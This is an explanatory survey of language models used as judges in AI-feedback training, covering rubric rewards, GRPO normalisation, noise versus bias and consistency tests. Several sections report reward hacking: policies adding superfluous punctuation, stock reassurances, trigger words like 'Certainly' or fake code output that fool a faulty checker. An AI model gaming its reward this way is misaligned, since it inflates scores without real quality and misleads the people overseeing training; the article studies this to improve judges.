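# Consistency and bias of language models used as judges in AI feedback training

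## How a language model's verdicts become a training reward

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then adjust its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, software can compute the reward by checking the result. No such check exists for a summary, a medical explanation or a piece of advice, so companies have long paid people to say which of two answers is better. In AI feedback training, a second language model, called the judge, does this work instead, and the model being trained is called the policy.

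Developers use language models as judges partly because they are cheaper than human labellers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labelling a pair of summaries with GPT-4 cost about six cents, less than a tenth of the price of a human label. Developers can also change what the training rewards by rewriting the judge's instructions, without a new round of human labelling. But the judge's faults also enter the reward, and which of them end up in the policy depends on how a verdict is turned into a change in the weights.

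A training step runs roughly as follows. The training program picks a prompt, and the policy generates several answers to it, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge reads the prompt, one or two of the answers and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. The program converts the verdict into a reward for each answer, then adjusts the policy's weights to make the answers with higher rewards slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. The next step starts from the updated policy.

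In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer, often from 1 to 10. Either format can use a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights, but in training rubrics are usually used with pointwise judging.

### Labels first, training afterwards

The older method puts a third model between the judge and the policy. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They collected prompts that tend to draw out harmful replies and had a model write two answers to each. They then gave the judge the conversation, one written principle, and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge had to pick the less harmful answer and prefer what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The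 team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which in their experience gave more robust results than using the same principle throughout.

The researchers took the probabilities the judge assigned to "(A)" and "(B)", rescaled them to add up to one, and used them as the label, so the judge did not have to write out a choice. This kind of label, called a soft label, can record a weak preference as 0.6 to 0.4. Soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1.

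Next comes the preference model, a separate model that reads a prompt with one answer and returns a score $r$. Training fits the scores to the judge's labels. If the judge gave the first answer probability $p$, the loss for that pair is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_2-r_1), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and it is smallest when $r_1-r_2=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.6 therefore asks for a gap of 0.41 between the two scores, and a label of 0.99 asks for 4.6. This helps to explain a detail in Bai and colleagues' procedure. When they let the judge reason in writing first, the reasoning usually named a winner, the probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 1, and the resulting policies gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities between 40% and 60% worked best of the settings they tried. On the formula above, that caps the gap any one pair can ask for at 0.41.

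The preference model in *Constitutional AI* learned from 182,831 comparisons labelled for harmlessness by a language model and 135,296 labelled for helpfulness by people. The policy was then trained using the preference model's scores as its reward, and crowdworkers rated the resulting model more harmless than models trained on human labels alone.

That experiment mixed human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared the two directly by training one policy on human labels and another on labels from the language model PaLM 2. Because the order of the answers affects the verdict, they queried the judge twice for each pair, swapping the order, and averaged the results. (The smallest judge picked the same position both times for 56% of pairs.) Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback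 policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both policies also learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the figures to 59% and 61%. On harmlessness, the AI-feedback policy did better, with 88% harmless answers against 76%.

The preference model learns from answers the policy wrote before training, and this is the method's weak point. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that training leads the policy to produce answers unlike these, so the preference model has to extrapolate. Its scores then contain some errors of its own as well as the judge's.

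### Scores during training

The alternative is to call the judge at every training step. Lee and colleagues tried this, asking the judge for a score from 1 to 10. They weighted each possible score by its probability, $s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$, rather than taking the most likely one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from the two-stage route 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length) when both methods used a judge of the same size.

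One number from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what counts. With a rubric, the developer decides. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, working from a reference answer. The judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

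Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The criterion's weight, $w_j$, is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Each pitfall is phrased as something the answer avoids, so avoiding it earns credit. In a second version, the judge saw the whole rubric but gave one overall score.

That second version did best. It beat plain 1-to-10 scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because that test has an answer key, whereas the HealthBench answers were graded by GPT-4o-mini, the same model that gave the rewards in training.

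Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that many open-ended applications now use rubric rewards. The formula has variants. *V-Rubrics* (2026) lets one confirmed pitfall cancel the credit for everything else, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the judge only for criteria that code cannot check. Judging can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), judge calls cost about $12 for a small run of 50 training steps with about seven criteria per prompt.

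### One prompt, eight answers

Suppose a user asks, "My father takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Can he take ibuprofen for his back?" The rubric has four criteria. The answer should state that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (essential, 1.0), suggest an alternative to ask a doctor about (important, 0.7), list warning signs of bleeding (optional, 0.3), and avoid telling the father to stop warfarin on his own (pitfall, 0.9). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets the first, second and fourth criteria earns 2.6/2.9, or 0.90.

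| Answer | States risk (1.0) | Alternative (0.7) | Warning signs (0.3) | Avoids pitfall (0.9) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.44 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.90 | +0.98 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.90 | +0.98 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes | 0.55 | −0.56 |
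| 7 | yes | no | yes | no | 0.45 | −1.02 |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes | 0.31 | −1.63 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics and that both rubric studies above use. An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to estimate how good an answer the policy can be expected to give. GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

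$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

This is the group-normalised advantage. The mean reward in the table is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so answer 1 gets (1.00 − 0.68)/0.22, or 1.44 when calculated from the unrounded mean and standard deviation. (The table divides by $n$ inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by $n-1$ shrinks every advantage for eight answers by about 6%.) Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. It limits the size of each change and penalises moving too far from a reference copy of the model. Because the advantages depend on comparison within the group, groups tend to be large, with 64 answers per prompt in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *Rubrics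 as Rewards*.

Answer 8 only recommends asking a pharmacist about interactions. If the judge mistakenly counts this as stating the bleeding risk, the answer's reward rises to 0.66 and its advantage rises from −1.63 to −0.36. The other answers' advantages also change, although their verdicts were correct. Answer 6 drops from −0.56 to −0.94, and answer 7 from −1.02 to −1.52. If the judge instead overrated all eight answers by the same amount, the mean reward would rise by that amount too, and no advantage would change.

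Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback: it can turn a single judging error into a large advantage, whichever criterion the error concerns. Suppose all eight answers deserve 0.90 and the judge wrongly credits one of them with the warning signs. That answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, which is larger than any in the table, and it would get the same advantage if the error concerned an essential criterion. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division for a related reason, which is that it gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that prompts on which only a few answers succeed would then count for less, and that the model may have the most to learn from those prompts.

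### Consistency, noise and bias

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict whenever nothing relevant to quality has changed, such as when it sees the same answer twice or the same pair in the other order. Its errors are either noise, which varies between calls and averages out over many of them, or bias, which shifts verdicts in the same direction each time and does not average out. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer can be consistent across repeated calls and still be wrong about quality.

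In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores from the same judge run ten times on the same material had a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05. The standard deviation between three different judges was 0.10 to 0.22, so rerunning one judge would not have revealed most of that disagreement.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, express the distinction as a formula for the variance of a model's average score over $n$ prompts, $m$ answers per prompt and $K$ judges out of a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$:

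$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompt}}+\frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{m}+\frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{mK}\right)+\frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

Each $V$ is a variance. The three terms in brackets come from differences between prompts, differences between answers, and leftover variation. Their contribution shrinks with more data. The last term comes from differences in how strict or lenient the judges are, and only adding judges reduces it. The formula does not capture bias that the whole panel shares.

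The way the formula separates errors is awkward for training, though. A judge's overall strictness cancels within a GRPO group, but a bias towards a feature that only some of the answers have, such as length or a confident tone, does not. Zhu and colleagues put that kind of interaction into the leftover term along with the noise.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained policies often added superfluous full stops and spaces to the end of summaries, and suspected reward hacking. Bai and colleagues found that with too much training, their models answered most provocative prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

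### Agreement with people

Most researchers evaluate a judge by how often it agrees with human raters, because the judge replaces those raters and open-ended questions have no answer key. Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with the human preference on 78% of summary pairs, about as often as people agreed with one another (an estimated 73–77%).

Human ratings are a more reliable standard for some tasks than for others, because people's agreement varies widely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters' scores correlated at 0.967 on average, so a judge whose scores differ greatly from theirs is probably wrong. People agree much less on subjective tasks, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats their agreement as a practical ceiling for any judge. Its judge correlated with the human consensus at 0.575 for image generation but only 0.156 for inventing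 acronyms. The acronym figure may reflect a bad judge, a vague task or both.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to how researchers collect ratings. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible must still choose one, and human raters and model judges may choose differently. In their test on toxic comments, the judge they selected with the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing raters to give several reasonable answers.

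Agreement with human preferences may also fail to predict how good the trained policy will be. Lee and colleagues trained preference models on labels from two versions of the judge's prompt. One model agreed with held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, yet the model with lower agreement produced the better policy. This is a single pair of runs, and the labels behind the better policy had agreed slightly more with people, but it is still a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points in accuracy.

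Instead of human raters, researchers can use a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or a panel of them that checks results but never supplies the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different companies. The models' agreement with human graders fell within the range reported between people. The researchers describe the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth.

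### Why training is different

A judge used for evaluation grades existing answers, so if it wrongly credits one in a hundred, the average score is slightly too high but such answers don't become more common. In training, the wrongly credited answer gets a higher advantage, so the policy produces similar answers more often and the judge has more of them to grade at the next step.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts as a judge with those of a panel, before and during training. On medical answers written before training, about 10% of the judge's verdicts credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected. During training, they looked only at criteria the policy had newly won credit for since the previous checkpoint. The whole panel rejected 39% of these early in the run and 65% by the end. The difference between 10% and 39% means little because the percentages have different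 bases. Between the 39% and 65% measurements, the policy's answers changed, but the judge and rubrics stayed the same.

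## What theory predicts about random and systematic errors in the reward

A judge's score for answer $i$ to a prompt can be written as true quality plus bias plus noise:

$$s_i = q_i + (c + b\,f_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's true quality. The brackets hold two kinds of bias: $c$ is an offset that every answer to the prompt receives, and $b$ is a bonus for some feature, such as length, with $f_i$ equal to 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The noise, $\varepsilon_i$, averages zero and is unrelated to the answer. GRPO starts by subtracting the group's mean score:

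$$s_i-\bar s=(q_i-\bar q)+b\,(f_i-\bar f)+(\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon)$$

The offset cancels out, as it did when the judge overrated all eight warfarin answers equally, but the bonus remains in every group where only some answers have the feature.

### How normalisation enlarges a small bonus

Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers, four of them long, and the judge adds 0.1 to the score of each long one. The mean score rises by 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.053, so the long answers get advantages of +0.94 and the short ones −0.94. (The standard deviation here is computed with $n-1$. Using $n$, as in the warfarin table, gives advantages of ±1.) A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because the bonus is the only difference between the scores.

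A length bonus should have the largest effect on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good. If true quality had a standard deviation of 0.22, as the rewards in the warfarin table did, and were unrelated to length, the average gap between long and short answers would be about 0.4 instead of 1.9.

Noise can produce advantages just as large, but these average out over many groups. Noise also raises the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks the effects of quality and the length bonus by the same factor, so it doesn't change how much quality the policy can give up for length and still gain reward.

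Whether a judge's error counts as bias or noise can depend on the training program. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first is biased, but if the program shuffles the order, each answer is equally likely to benefit, and the error behaves like noise.

When the judge can only accept or reject answers, the damage from an error depends on how many other answers it accepts. If all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 (the 2.65 of the warfarin example, recalculated with $n-1$). If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets only about 0.5. Wrong acceptances therefore do the most damage on hard prompts, where the policy produces few correct answers.

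### What more samples can and cannot remove

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, without normalising rewards within a group. Reward noise that averages zero leaves the expected update unchanged but adds variance, which shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ for $K$ independent samples.

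For bias, let $B$ be the average bias over the answers the policy currently writes. The expected squared error of the update is then

$$\frac{\text{variance of one sample's update}}{K}+\lVert\nabla B\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla B$ is the change in the weights that would raise $B$ fastest. The first term vanishes with enough samples and the second doesn't depend on $K$ at all. In the length example, $B$ is 0.1 times the share of long answers, so its gradient points towards writing more of them, and a larger sample only estimates that direction more accurately. A constant offset has a gradient of zero and does no lasting harm even here.

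The same analysis can help decide whether to spend a fixed budget on better judgements or on more of them, though neither choice changes the bias. If doubling the spending on each judgement halves the noise variance, as averaging two independent calls to the same judge would, Timor and colleagues' bound on the added variance is the same for both options. If some of the noise remains however much is spent on each judgement, it is better to buy cheaper judgements of more answers.

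### When noise only slows learning

Much of the theory comes from mathematics and programming, where a checker, which may be a program or a language model, accepts or rejects each answer. Two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their difference is Youden's index:

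$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, a coin toss has a $J$ of 0, and a checker that accepts wrong answers more readily than correct ones has a negative $J$. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, show how $J$ fits the decomposition above. If $q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average verdict is $\text{FPR}+J\,q$. The false positive rate is an offset that cancels within the group, and $J$ scales what the policy can learn about quality.

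Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to predict the course of training with GRPO. In their simplest model, $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, and it changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the verdicts. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. With a positive $J$, wrong answers die out however noisy the checker is, and noise affects only how long this takes. By their estimate, a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

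The result assumes that the reward is accept or reject, that updates are small, that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, and that there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. It also assumes that the policy occasionally gets the prompt right at the start, because at $p=1$ nothing changes.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python while flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at random. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training.

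| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction around $J = 0$ is clear, but the claim about the end point is not settled, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps while the noisier ones were still behind. Even in theory, the claim does not hold once training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, as GRPO often does. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower positive $J$ leaves more wrong answers there.

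The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 differ because $\sigma$ differs. On a prompt that the policy gets right 13% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.55 if the checker's only fault is rejecting correct answers, and 0.68 if its only fault is accepting wrong ones. These ratios overstate the difference in practice, because with groups of eight the first checker would reject every answer in most groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. The ratio is still higher for the checker that did better in the experiment.

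Gupta and Joshi compare other experiments with random errors, which agree only partly with the theory. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained models for a fixed time with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

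The harm from errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. If only $J$ mattered, flipping individual verdicts should have done less harm, because $J$ was 0.8 in that case and 0.7 with 15% of groups flipped. A likely reason for the difference is that a group of eight wrong answers produces no update, whether its verdicts are all correct or all reversed, but reversing one verdict gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.5.

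Real errors lie between these cases. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined errors among eight answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi give the correlation between these errors as 0.53, though the difficulty of the prompts may explain part of it. If all eight answers are correct but a checker rejects them because of their notation, for example, the error cancels and the policy merely learns nothing from that prompt.

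*Spurious Rewards* (2026) reports that random rewards, for which $J=0$, raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on one test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. An improved score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge's rewards were informative.

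### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Language-model judges depart most from the assumption that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A judge that favors longer answers violates it, and a model judging its own answers may violate it by giving them extra credit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such violations. They trained two small models on sums with decimal numbers, where code can check every answer, and built specific faults into the checker.

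In one set of runs reported by Gupta and Joshi, the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of otherwise normal working, and accuracy rose before levelling off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code-like text followed by a made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

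These runs are a counterexample to using $J$ as a guarantee. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and its $J$, which equals $1-\text{FPR}$, could not fall below zero. The theory of random errors therefore predicts that accuracy might stall but could not fall. Accuracy fell because the checker's errors favoured a way of answering that was usually wrong, and training made it more common.

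Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the words by conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. Rewarding a trigger that is common at the start leads to collapse if its conditional advantage is negative, and usually to a plateau if it is positive. Rare triggers with negative conditional advantage tended to disappear because correct answers outcompeted them, but rare triggers that accompanied good answers could still spread.

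The initial error rate predicted the training results poorly. In a further test, the checker accepted answers that were numerically close to the right one. Accepting close answers on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results, probably because it taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Wrong rejections did much less harm. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. The policy can escape a penalty by avoiding whatever triggers it, and it is then rewarded for correct answers. In this case, avoiding the penalty also led to an unwanted change of language.

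Gupta and Joshi find the same division across the wider literature. Errors that a policy can exploit cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first, while systematic errors that it cannot exploit behave more like noise. In one of their examples, incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. In another, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes, which lowered performance by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. However, it isn't known in advance which errors are exploitable, because that depends on what the policy can write. Policies have exploited most but not all of the biases that researchers injected into rubric judges. The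 evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives conditions for the harmful case, in which the reward rises while the share of correct answers falls. It assumes a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers the checker accepts and $h$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If $a$ rises from 50% to 60% while $h$ rises from 20% to 40%, the reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%. In general, the share of correct answers falls when $a\,\dot h>(1-h)\,\dot a$, where the dots mark rates of change.

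Whether $h$ grows depends on how the model generalises. Let $g_C$, $g_E$ and $g_R$ be the changes in the weights that would most raise the log-probability of correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers. Then $h$ grows when

$$(g_E-g_C)\cdot(g_C-g_R)+h\,\lVert g_E-g_C\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second is never negative and increases with $h$, so errors can speed up their own growth. Like Timor and colleagues, they leave out group normalisation. Gupta and Joshi list a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as an open problem.

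Moya and colleagues also show that the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients from a training run would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, because only the verdicts affect training. No method can detect the errors from those records, however complete, unless it starts with knowledge of which answers are right. Detecting them takes outside information, such as a person's check of a sample of the accepted answers.

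### How accurate a judge has to be

Gupta and Joshi report that judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The figures come from the *VerifyBench* paper by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, using four language models and one rule-based program as judges. VerifyBench tests how well models can tell whether an answer matches a reference answer.

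| Source of the reward | Accuracy on VerifyBench | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| math-verify (a program) | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |

Half of the benchmark's answers are correct, so $J$, in the last column, is twice the accuracy minus 1. All five values are well above zero, so Rad and colleagues' theory would predict slower learning from the weaker judges but no damage. To have caused damage, those judges must either have made errors that were not random or have been much less accurate on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark. The second explanation is plausible because Qwen3-1.7B was right only 51.5% of the time on a harder set of disputed answers.

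The thresholds are rough because the experiment used only one policy and had no judge with an accuracy between 81% and 92%. The turning point could be anywhere in that range, or could change with the task. The judges also saw a reference answer, which open-ended questions don't have. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and none of the twelve models that Yan and colleagues tested this way scored above 80.2%. The 92% figure therefore can't be used as a standard for judging advice or summaries. Some of these models might do no harm as judges there, since a wrong verdict may concern only a small difference in quality.

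Above the threshold, extra accuracy may do little to improve the trained policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that was far more accurate than math-verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also cite a checklist-based judge that scored worse than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A small set of human labels can measure a bias that averaging cannot remove. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People then label 500 similar pairs and pick the longer answer in 55% of them, while the judge picks it in 68%. The 13-point difference estimates the judge's bias. Subtracting it from 70% gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 57% of the full set.

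Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the training loss. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the preference model and trains the policy directly on labelled pairs. With $\ell(\hat z_i)$ for the loss on pair $i$ under the AI label and $\ell(z_i)$ for the loss under the human label, the corrected loss is

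$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}}\ell(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}w_i\,\bigl[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\bigr]$$

The first sum uses the $N$ pairs that only the judge labelled. The second estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss, using $n$ pairs that both the judge and humans labelled. The weight $w_i$ accounts for the two sets of answers coming from different models. It is large for pairs that the model behind the AI-labelled set would write often and the model behind the human-labelled set would write rarely.

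The correction needs fewer human labels when the judge agrees with people more often. If they disagree on a share $\nu$ of pairs, the error due to the limited number of human labels, $n$, scales with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$. At 10% disagreement, 1,000 human labels make this error about as small as 10,000 would without the judge.

In a test on generating positive film reviews, the corrected method beat the starting model 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels and 96.1% for DPO with every label correct. These results support the method less than they seem to, because Xia and colleagues simulated the judge's bias by flipping 40% of labels at random, which adds noise rather than a systematic error such as a preference for long answers. In addition, the "human" labels in this task came from GPT-4o-mini.

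The method treats human labels as the truth, so it copies any bias that people share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and shows that averaging over raters would not remove such a shift. The effect of stress is a hypothesis to test, and the paper has no data on its size.

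The correction also needs human-labelled answers that cover what the judge sees. If no human-labelled pair contains a trick that misleads the judge, the correction misses the resulting error. Training tends to produce answers unlike the earlier ones, which the labelled set may not cover. A second method from Xia and colleagues re-estimates the bias at each step, giving more weight to human-labelled answers that the current policy is likely to write. This helps only while the policy still writes answers similar to some in the human-labelled set.

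Fresh labels during training avoid that problem but may have to be frequent. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at every tenth step, runs that had levelled off too low recovered most of the lost accuracy. The run that had collapsed still collapsed, but a little more slowly, and the researchers had to use the correct checker at every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the policy mostly kept the trigger in its answers and learned to combine it with correct working.

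## Tests that repeat or reorder the same judgement

Researchers can test a judge's consistency without the human ratings or answer key needed to test its accuracy. They can ask for the same judgement again, swap the order of two answers, or check for contradictions among the judge's pairwise comparisons of several answers. When the verdict changes, either one verdict was wrong or the answers were too close for the choice to matter much.

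### Asking again

The simplest measure of repeatability is the flip rate. If a judge compares the same two answers $N$ times and its most common verdict comes up $n_{\max}$ times, the flip rate is $1-n_{\max}/N$. A judge that picks answer A in 43 of 50 trials has a flip rate of 14%.

Raw agreement between runs can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the others. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

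$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from shuffling the same verdicts at random among the answers. Suppose two runs agree on 90% of summaries. If the judge accepts half of all summaries, chance would produce 50% disagreement, so alpha is 0.8, which researchers commonly treat as good. If the judge accepts 90% of summaries, chance would produce only 18% disagreement, and alpha falls to 0.44.

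In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the judges assessed whether a summary was faithful to its source, agreement between runs (alpha) was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.63 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they compared two chatbots' conversations, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

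*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used far more repeats on fewer questions. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two answers 50 times. The flip rate averaged 13.6% overall, but 23.6% on 15 of the questions and 2.9% on the other 14. One question reached 56%, which is possible because a tie counted as a third verdict. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so these rates are probably higher than in a typical comparison between a strong and a weak model.

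The theory of random errors gives a rough estimate of how such flips would affect training. If they were random and the judge never declared a tie, a flip rate of $f$ would correspond to $J=1-2f$, measured against the judge's own usual verdict. $J$ would be 0.73 for the average question and 0.53 for the less stable ones, so learning would take up to about twice as long but would still go in the direction the judge usually favours.

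In the same study, scores for the same answer also varied between calls, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the 10-point scale. The average gap between the two answers to a question was smaller, at 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the scoring noise is roughly normal, scoring each answer once would put two answers with a true gap of 0.3 in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

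### What temperature explains

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching on the provider's computers. Answer order may also have contributed, because the main experiment shuffled the answers between trials. A judge that always picks the answer in the same position would change its choice about half the time, and one question did have a flip rate of 50% at temperature zero.

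Setting a judge's temperature to zero makes it more repeatable but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the losses they measured on summaries were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Taking a majority vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

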